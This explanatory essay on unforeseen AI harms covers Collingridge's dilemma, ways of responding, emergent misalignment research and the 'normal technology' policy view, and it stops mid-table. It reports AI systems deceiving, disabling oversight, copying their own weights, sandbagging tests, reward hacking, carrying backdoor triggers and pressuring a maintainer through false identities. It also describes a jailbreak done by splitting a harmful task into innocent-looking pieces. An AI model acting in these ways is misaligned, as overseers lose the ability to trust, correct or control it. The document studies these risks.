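# Dealing with unforeseen AI harms: detection, management, mitigation, and how much to spend on them

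## What an unforeseen AI harm is and the ways of dealing with one

An unforeseen AI harm is damage caused by an AI system, of a kind or on a scale that people did not expect or did not prepare for when they built or released the system. Before release, governments and developers can hold a system back until they know more about it. After release, they can monitor it, stop it if it does damage, and repair the damage. Most policies combine the two approaches, but people disagree about how much of each to use and how much to spend.

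Much of the worry concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots that write text and computer code on request are a familiar example. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, asked industry for advice on agents in January 2026 and described them as able to plan and take actions that affect real systems, with little or no human oversight. Somebody may still catch a mistake in a chatbot's text before it does harm, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending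 an email.

### Three ways to be caught out

Sometimes nobody has named the harm at all. Cars had filled the streets of Los Angeles for decades before Haagen-Smit discovered, in the 1950s, that their exhaust produced photochemical smog. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts smog in the same class as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer, which Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s. In such cases people could identify and measure the substance but did not know how it caused harm. The article concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does, because many new technologies do their damage in well-understood ways.

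In other cases people have already identified the kind of harm but are surprised by its form. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 had listed problems of control among the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, set some advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real online projects and people, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often commercial products misbehave. It was easy to list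 "an agent exceeds its task" as a risk, but a defence written for that general entry might well have missed a pressure campaign by invented people against one maintainer.

People also fail to prepare for some harms that they predict correctly. Climate change is a clear example. Scientists have known its basic mechanism for more than a century, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the subject reached the policy agenda two or three decades after they confirmed that the effect could be large.

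These cases are hard to separate cleanly, since a vague enough description makes almost any harm look foreseen, but they call for different remedies. More forecasting would have done little for the climate, because the harm was already forecast and the response lacked money and political will. A government can't prepare specifically for a harm that nobody has named, but it can pay people to look for damage of any sort and keep the means to stop a system quickly.

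### Why general-purpose AI produces surprises

Engineers train a general-purpose model on a great deal of data, rather than programming its skills one at a time, and then test it to find out what it can do. These tests are incomplete. One standard method is red-teaming, in which a group of people or automated systems searches for a model's weaknesses as an adversary would. Bengio and colleagues report that its results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has, and that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and may behave differently in the two. A model's abilities also change after its initial training, and a growing share of improvement comes from techniques that developers apply later, such as letting a model use more computing power on each answer.

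Other people then decide what to use the model for. A model that can draft a polite business letter can also draft a fraudulent one, and the developer cannot test for uses that nobody has tried yet. Earlier technologies with many possible uses caused the same difficulty. The smartphone's effects on road safety and adolescent social life depended on what drivers and teenagers did with it, so inspecting the handset would not have revealed them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places AI among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. A rule for AI as a whole is therefore likely to restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

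Finally, unforeseen harms can come from AI systems interacting with each other. Engineers who study the safety of complex systems have long looked for hazards that arise between components, or between components and the people around them. A developer can test its own agent at length, but will find it much harder to test that agent alongside dozens of other companies' agents, some of which will not exist until after release.

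### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and are able to change the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, argued that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

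His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or its rules of use, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, the car was very hard to change. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Groups with an interest in keeping a technology as it is also form, and they resist changes to it.

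AI policymakers now face the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge did not think prediction could be improved enough to solve this problem. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and that finding and undoing them costs little. Some AI releases are much easier to correct than others. A company that offers a model as an online service can widen access in stages and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Bernardi, Mukobi and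 colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with access to the parameters can remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Even a restricted release may spread beyond its intended users. Someone leaked Meta's Llama model online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request.

The options for dealing with a harm also narrow over time, as more organisations can afford to train models of a given capability. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A restriction that covers three companies this year may have to cover thirty in a few years to have the same effect.

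Croy has a good objection to Collingridge's remedy. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how bad the mistakes will be and how often they will happen, which Collingridge says nobody can know early. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on the air, nobody could have decided how much to spend on monitoring it. The unforeseen mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, in which case the money would be wasted. Croy concludes that the effects of most technologies can be predicted to some useful degree, and that developers should keep some easily corrected options among those they pursue. This seems right, and it means that staying flexible still requires some estimate of the risk.

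Some complex technologies have also been managed better than the dilemma alone would suggest. Civil aviation and nuclear power are too complicated for their risks to be calculated exactly, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both, with some reservations, as well managed. Their operators are competent and run either a small number of sites or highly standardised equipment. Safeguards overlap so that one failure does not become a catastrophe, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. AI is only partly similar. Rather few companies train the most capable models, which makes training easier to regulate, but use of those models is as dispersed as smartphone use.

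### One harm from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows where the different responses act. Suppose two thousand pharmacies use AI agents from several companies to reorder stock, and a factory delay makes one type of insulin scarce. Each agent has instructions not to run out, so when deliveries are late, it orders a few extra weeks' supply. These orders empty the wholesalers, the shortage prompts bigger orders, and within days some hospitals cannot get the drug.

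*Detection* is noticing that a harm, or behaviour likely to cause one, is under way. A wholesaler might notice that orders have tripled while prescriptions have stayed flat. Until someone compares the two figures, the trouble looks like an ordinary factory problem. Detection is still a young practice. After three workshops and a literature review in 2025, NIST (2026) catalogued gaps and open questions in monitoring AI systems after release, along with repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

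*Management* is the work between noticing the harm and ending it. In the insulin case, pharmacies pause their agents, wholesalers cancel duplicate orders and ration what is left, someone warns the hospitals, and investigators collect the agents' records. Management goes badly when nobody knows how far the harm extends. Japan's AI Safety Institute assumes that incidents are inevitable and warns that operators who cannot see an incident's scope may suspend far more than they need to. With insulin, that could mean shutting off automatic ordering for every medicine in the country.

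*Mitigation* makes a harm less likely or less damaging without forbidding the technology. The pharmacies might cap the size of any automatic order, or have a person approve unusual ones. The health service might hold a reserve of insulin, which would help even if the next shortage had a cause nobody had thought of. That is a large part of why such measures appeal when the harm is unforeseen.

*Prevention* would have come before the first order. Some of it is ordinary product design, such as an agent that refuses to buy far more than usual. *Heavy prevention* means restrictions imposed before anyone has shown harm, such as licences to develop, bans on release, or a halt to training. A regulator might have kept stock-ordering agents off the market until their makers proved that thousands of them could run together safely. That would have averted the shortage, but it would also have denied pharmacies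 a useful service in all the years when nothing went wrong. The regulator would also have needed some reason to worry about stock ordering rather than a hundred other uses.

Deliberate misuse follows a similar course. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to damage into five steps and ask what could interrupt each one. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to particular employees.

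| Step | In the phishing example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a capable general-purpose model | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, or not building the capability |
| Diffusion | The criminal gains access to the model | Releasing in stages; cutting off customers who break the terms |
| Use | The criminal generates messages aimed at a firm's staff | Avoidance: making staff names and contact details harder to find |
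| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal reaches secret files | Defence: staff training, warning tools, fewer people with access |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms maker's secrets to a foreign state | Remedy: false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files mislead |

Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist or who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the later steps *adaptation*, and a society's capacity for it *resilience*. Adaptation leaves the model available to honest users. It also still works after someone has leaked or copied the model, when restrictions on release no longer do.

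"Mitigation" means different things in different fields. In climate policy, it means cutting emissions at their source, which is closer to prevention. Bengio and colleagues count red lines and prohibitions as methods of risk mitigation. The argument over AI harms is easier to follow if mitigation keeps its narrower meaning and bans are classed as prevention.

*Incident* is defined even more loosely. When the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a national hub for reporting AI incidents, it found no universally agreed definition and borrowed the terms "AI incident" and "AI hazard" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In slides presented in May 2026, NIST separates attacks on AI systems from harm arising from an AI system's use or failure. A *near miss* is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

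Which events count depends on whether the definition requires damage or a breach of the operator's limits. American agencies now also use the term *control incident*, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that breach its operator's limits. The case of the British agent with the false identities fits that description although the agent did no damage. Under a definition that requires damage, it would be a near miss at most. A reporting scheme that collected only control incidents would omit the insulin shortage, in which patients suffer although every agent has stayed within its permissions.

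There are three competing views on how to combine these tools. The first favours research, monitoring and mitigation, and avoids heavy prevention. The second puts prevention first on grounds of *precaution*, which means restricting an activity because of a possible harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. The third, a middle position, is to restrict only on a *trigger*, a finding agreed in advance that obliges a developer or government to add safeguards or stop. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from a Singapore conference on AI, also recommends setting warning signs and thresholds in advance, and raises the questions of who should watch for the signs and who decides whether a risk is worth taking. The three views differ on whether people will notice new harms in time, whether they can contain and repair them, how much money a given risk justifies, and what prevention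 costs.

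## Which serious harms might appear, and how well earlier ones were foreseen

A plan for unforeseen harms has to start from a list of the foreseen ones, since that list shows which harms already get money and attention. The most widely backed list is in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped write. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. They confined the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. They also used only evidence published before December 2025, and some of their statements about what AI cannot yet do quickly became outdated.

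### Misuse in cyberattacks and biology

Someone attacking a computer network has to find a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, and stay inside long enough to steal or destroy something. AI can do much of this work. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) explain in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the attacker got the model to carry out the operation by splitting it into tasks that each looked innocent and withholding their shared purpose.

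Experts disagree about how much damage attackers' use of AI adds. Attacks of several types have increased, but Bengio and colleagues point out that better detection could account for part of the rise. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first, although a hospital or power company, unlike a criminal, needs some assurance that a tool is reliable before using it.

One technical barrier to AI-powered malware seems to have weakened since Bengio and colleagues wrote. They described experimental malware that contacted an AI company's service while running, so the company could easily disrupt it by suspending the account. They judged the models of the time too large for attackers to build into the malware itself. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, powered by publicly available models. The worm changed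 its strategy as it spread, and because the models ran locally, there was no account to suspend. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, regard the worm as more worrying than that summer's incidents at the large AI companies.

In biology, people fear that AI will give those with little training the knowledge to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Specialised biological tools are also a concern. Researchers used one to design a substantially modified virus from scratch, though it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

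Even if an AI does well on a troubleshooting test, a novice still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill to make a weapon, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier these are. The best evidence would come from an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A later one found that AI helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Researchers have to use harmless stand-ins because the real experiment could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so experts may disagree about this for a long time.

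### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use the term *loss of control* only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that misbehaves until its operator switches it off would not qualify. In their scenarios, a system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives it the opportunity, for example through access to cloud computing or permission to make payments.

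The tendency could arise without anyone intending it. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the rewards may capture only part of what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong general rule. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location. Developers call a system *misaligned* when its behavior tends to conflict with what people intended.

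The more alarming evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been led to treat as its own code and parameters to a new server. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but the researchers had set up the situations to invite it. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, mainly because agents lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from surprises. Developers are working hard to remove these weaknesses.

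### Accidents among interacting agents

Harm can also arise when every system does roughly what its owner wanted. In Germany's fuel market, sellers' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other and prices rose, although nobody had agreed to raise them. During the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems reacted to one another's trades and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the market's value within minutes. Fernández Ashman and colleagues use both cases to argue that regulators should expect similar trouble from AI agents. They also cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a water supply and, through their interactions, used it up faster until the system collapsed.

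Newer agents can fail in additional ways. One agent's mistake can become another's input, and agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. Such shared mistakes are hard to avoid while a few models support applications in health care, finance and education.

It is unclear how common such accidents will be. The fuel and trading programs were much simpler than today's agents, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that research on older multi-agent software applies to agents built on language models. They found little evidence of these failures in deployed systems, but that is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator who examines one company's agent may find nothing wrong with it. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues complained that the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents assumed a single system was at fault. The German price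 rise would have been hard to report under such a rule.

### Slow damage to work, trust and institutions

Some possible harms would build up over years. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies include tasks that general-purpose AI could perform or assist with. So far, the effects on employment are concentrated among certain groups of workers. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. But on one online labour platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and several studies have found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Economists who expect modest effects think that new kinds of work will appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation. More pessimistic economists think AI may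 eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than a person, including the tasks in those new kinds of work.

Trust could suffer if AI makes persuasion easy. In an experiment with 76,977 people, conversations with AI moved opinions on policy by about 12 percentage points. Larger models persuaded more, by roughly 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. There is less cause for concern outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, and a propagandist still has to get people to look at the material. Propaganda that reaches people indirectly, through AI models' answers, may matter more. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how a Russian network called Pravda got pro-Kremlin narratives into several AI models, which then repeated them to users as ordinary information.

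Institutions depend on people who can check AI's work, and relying on AI may weaken their ability to do so. Clinicians' rate of detecting tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. The idea that such losses could weaken oversight in hospitals, courts or ministries is speculative. Researchers have no accepted way to measure this effect, so there is good reason to worry that it would go unnoticed.

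### How people look for harms in advance

Organisations have several methods for finding harms before they happen. In *threat modelling*, analysts map the steps by which a harm could come about, often starting from an imagined attacker. The AI companies Meta and Anthropic use it to anticipate misuse. It helps a company decide where to put its defences, but it covers only the paths that somebody has thought of. It is also weakest where there is no attacker, as in the German fuel market.

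*Horizon scanning* means watching research, news and statistics for early signs of change. SCAI's conference statement proposed watching computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, job losses, lawsuits, expert testimony, and the spread of fake content, impersonation and cyberattacks. Such a scan can detect a harm that no one predicted if the harm leaves traces in something people already record. It may not reveal the cause, as would have been the case with the smog in Los Angeles.

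Developers also run *capability tests*, which measure what a model can do, from answering biology questions to breaking into a practice network. A high score can reveal a dangerous ability before release. A reassuring score is less reliable, partly because models in some experiments scored lower on specially built tests when told that a high score would restrict their use. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further on a small, specialised set of examples) to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a company relying on those scores would have missed the loss of accuracy.

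*Forecasting panels* ask a group of people to put probabilities or dates on future events. Some use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires intended to bring them towards agreement. Panels are useful for comparing risks that would otherwise be hard to compare, but they can't give a probability for a harm that nobody thought to ask about.

### Emergent misalignment

A discovery from early 2025 offers a rare check on expert foresight, because the discoverers asked other researchers what they expected before publishing it. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, had been studying whether language models can describe their own learned behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000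 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as flawed.

As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. They then asked it to rate its alignment with human values, and it answered 40. This seemed odd, so they investigated further. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, so they tried harmless questions instead. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans. When asked what to do about a tiresome husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley called the discovery a "totally accidental finding". Training on one bad habit had produced malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect the team named *emergent misalignment*.

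Malicious answers made up 20% of replies to a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, lists the main comparisons that helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, the malicious answers also appeared only after the trigger, so anyone testing that model without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

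Before publishing, the team gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This evidence is limited because it is one experimenter's summary and because the result was chosen for publication partly for being striking. Some people said afterwards that they had seen it coming, but a survey taken before people know the results is better evidence than what they recall afterwards. One of those who claimed foresight had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, and he admitted that he was surprised anyway.

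Other groups soon found the effect in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to find in training data. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The results were milder under more realistic conditions. Training that let models cheat on real coding tasks made them deceive and sabotage oversight more often, but did not make them malicious in general.

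Researchers disagree about how serious emergent misalignment is, and much of the dispute is about measurement. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports on models trained on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of their 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment, which is close to some rates reported for models trained on deliberately bad data. Either harmless training can also cause the problem, or the standard test counts some answers that don't reflect malice. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* favours the explanation that fine-tuning damages the model's inhibitions and leaves it sounding more like an ordinary person on the internet. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single overall rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that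 a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

The effect itself is better established. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that 26.8% of answers were misaligned after training on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. It is less clear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment with 200 harmless training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found an almost instant apparent cure, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were evened out, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A developer's quick cure might therefore depend on incidental formatting, such as answer length.

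This harm was a new form of a familiar problem. The experiment with the coin had already shown that a model may draw the wrong lesson from its training. But a company checking a set of coding examples in 2024 would have looked for bad code, and had no reason to ask whether the examples would change the model's advice about marriage.

Researchers have since made the effect partly predictable. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, that sometimes revealed the problem before sampled answers did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for rating training data in advance on features such as whether it teaches a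 coherent bad character and whether the bad behaviour looks intentional. Within about eighteen months, developers could reasonably screen for an effect that had been discovered by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises most follow-up studies for presenting coincidental discoveries without a common principle to guide the search.

### The record on capabilities and on agents

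Experts have also misjudged how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped Bengio and colleagues with forecasts of AI capabilities, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The median is the middle answer, so the error isn't limited to a few sceptics. Benchmarks can overstate how useful a model is in practice, and an error about test scores need not mean an equal error about harm. Still, if a harm depends on a capability, experts who expect the capability too late will probably expect the harm too late. Governments that schedule their defences by the median forecast should allow for harms arriving earlier.

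The agent incidents of 2026 were mostly of a kind that researchers had already described. Matias and Zhang recount that OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation that summer, and that a search then found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Bengio and colleagues had earlier described models that exploit loopholes in tests and evade oversight, and had explained why internet access and permissions make such behaviour more dangerous. They had also noted that testing for dangerous capabilities may mean prompting a model to do dangerous things.

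The form the harm took was less expected. Safety plans usually assume that developers discover dangers during testing and that the public is exposed to them after release. Here the test itself exposed outsiders who had no part in it and no warning. The British agent with the false identities also acted during an exercise. Stronger barriers around the tests, and someone checking what the agents were doing outside them, would have helped much more than a longer list of risks.

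### What this means for a budget

Suppose a government divides $100 million for research on AI harms equally among cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and lost jobs. Much of that money would be well spent. The agent incidents fall under loss of control or cyberattacks, and a programme on either subject could have paid for better containment if its terms had been broad enough. If the grant covered only attacks by human criminals, no one would have been responsible for a laboratory's own test agents.

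The fuel-price case fits none of the four headings. Emergent misalignment now fits one of them, but it was found because researchers followed up a strange score in a 2024 study of whether models can describe themselves. A funder who insisted on results against a named threat might well have rejected that study or discouraged the follow-up. This is a reason to keep part of the budget not tied to named risks, so that it can pay for following up odd results as well as for general monitoring and ways of stopping a system.

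One reasonable objection to funding that isn't assigned to a named risk is that it is hard to tell whether a project has succeeded, and managers may end up funding whatever interests them. Paying for follow-up after an anomaly has appeared reduces this problem, because there is then something definite to explain, but it can't remove the problem, because somebody must first be looking for anomalies. SCAI's statement acknowledges that disagreement over which catastrophes are likely calls for a range of approaches, and for more people and resources than any single risk would need.

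The record does not show how large the unassigned share of funding should be. It consists of a few cases that became well known because they surprised people, while harms that someone predicted and quietly prevented are much harder to count. A funder could reasonably start with a modest share and increase it if the anomalies investigated with that money keep turning out to matter.

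## The case for research and monitoring without heavy prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to follow a course similar to that of electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies but took decades to do it. They describe the rival view as the belief that AI will become *superintelligent*, meaning so much more capable than people that nobody may be able to control it. They reject that view but doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement, and much of their advice concerns what a government should do while it continues.

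### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a worldview and don't number its premises. One fair reconstruction is this:

1. People cannot reliably identify and rank the harms of a general-purpose technology before they put it to use.
2. Nobody can give a well-grounded probability for an AI catastrophe, so adding up expected costs and benefits cannot justify restricting AI.
3. Whether an AI capability does harm depends on how someone uses it. The main defences therefore belong *downstream* of the model, in the places where an attack or accident would do its damage.
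4. Some policies help whichever forecast about AI is right. Limiting who may have powerful AI helps under one forecast and does damage under the other.
5. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
6. Research and monitoring reduce the uncertainty, and people on both sides can support them.
7. Therefore governments should pay for research, monitoring and resilience, avoid heavy prevention, and be ready to change course.

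A reader who thinks we can roughly estimate the probability of catastrophe could still accept most of this argument. Its conclusion would be much harder to accept for anyone who denies that restrictions do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Ranking risks before anyone uses the system

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about ranking with the example of a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The test records contained those prescriptions, so the tool was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A more careful team might have caught this, but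 it was an ordinary mistake in a single-purpose tool, and a general-purpose model has far more uses to check.

The difficulty of anticipating failures also gives Narayanan and Kapoor a reason for optimism. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They conclude that organisations are slow to hand important decisions to systems whose failures they can't anticipate, partly because regulators hold them back. If that continues, people will have time to notice many harms while they are still small.

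They object to how the probabilities are derived. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar accidents, which statisticians call a *reference class*. A poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of catastrophic AI risk have neither past cases nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain. A restriction intended to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely, so even a good estimate of the original risk wouldn't be enough for a government to decide whether to impose it.

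### Defences downstream of the model

A request to a model for a persuasive email to an office worker might come from a marketing department or from a criminal running a phishing attack, and the text could be the same in both cases. The email becomes harmful through the criminal's plan to combine it with stolen passwords and other pieces, and the model has no access to that plan. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, but then it also refuses the marketers. If the developer narrows the refusals, the criminal can disguise the request, as the attacker whom Anthropic caught in 2025 did.

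Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the effort into email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which work against a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the necessary materials. They think the same defences would help against a misaligned AI, because it would also struggle to break into a power grid that is well secured against criminals. AI can strengthen these defences too. Google, for instance, has added language models to its *fuzzing* tools, which feed a program many odd inputs to find flaws.

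They still want regulators to act wherever people use AI for highly consequential decisions, and they cite self-driving cars as a success. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. State and federal officials mostly gathered evidence and set standards, and could threaten to revoke a company's licence. So even their favourite example involves a licence, but one for operating cars on public roads, not for developing a model. They distinguish regulating the use of AI from regulating its development.

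Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about what social media's recommendation algorithms have done to society, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and expect some future uses of AI to resemble social media in this respect. This is a large concession, because their approach depends on noticing harm after release, and it explains why they put so much weight on gathering evidence early.

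### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

- **Broad social resilience.** Governments protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Groundwork for defence and policy.** This includes research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
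- **Measures that help whatever AI becomes.** Examples are early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Measures that help if AI is normal.** These include promoting competition, partly through open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and spreading authority among several regulators.

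They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning that a government would not regret adopting them under either forecast. The policies may still be expensive, and some may not be the best use of the money.

Unlike the others, the fourth group might, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it, cautiously and for now. This conflicts with their advice that policies should be at least harmless if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, because open releases, as they describe them, could do harm in that case. The recommendation makes sense only if a normal future is considerably more likely than the alternative, or if the alternative is less bad than people fear. They say they have not tried to quantify probabilities and are describing what they see as the median outcome. But judging one future likely enough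 to act on still means judging its probability, and that judgement has no better reference class than the estimates they criticise.

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise can work on research funding, because each side can pursue its own questions without undoing the other's work. A compromise on open models is likely to satisfy nobody, since one side wants fewer actors to have powerful AI and the other wants more. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on what happens after a capability exists. They point out, for example, how little anyone knows about how criminals actually use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so its coverage depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. They also suggest *adversarial collaborations*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

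"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should judge every AI policy partly by how it affects the evidence about AI's risks. This test can favour either open or closed models. Open models let more researchers look for risks, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily watch how people use it.

### Marchant and Stevens's four approaches

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their account of resilience partly from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens divide the ways of governing a new technology into four types, two that act before harm occurs and two that act mainly afterwards.

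| Approach | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
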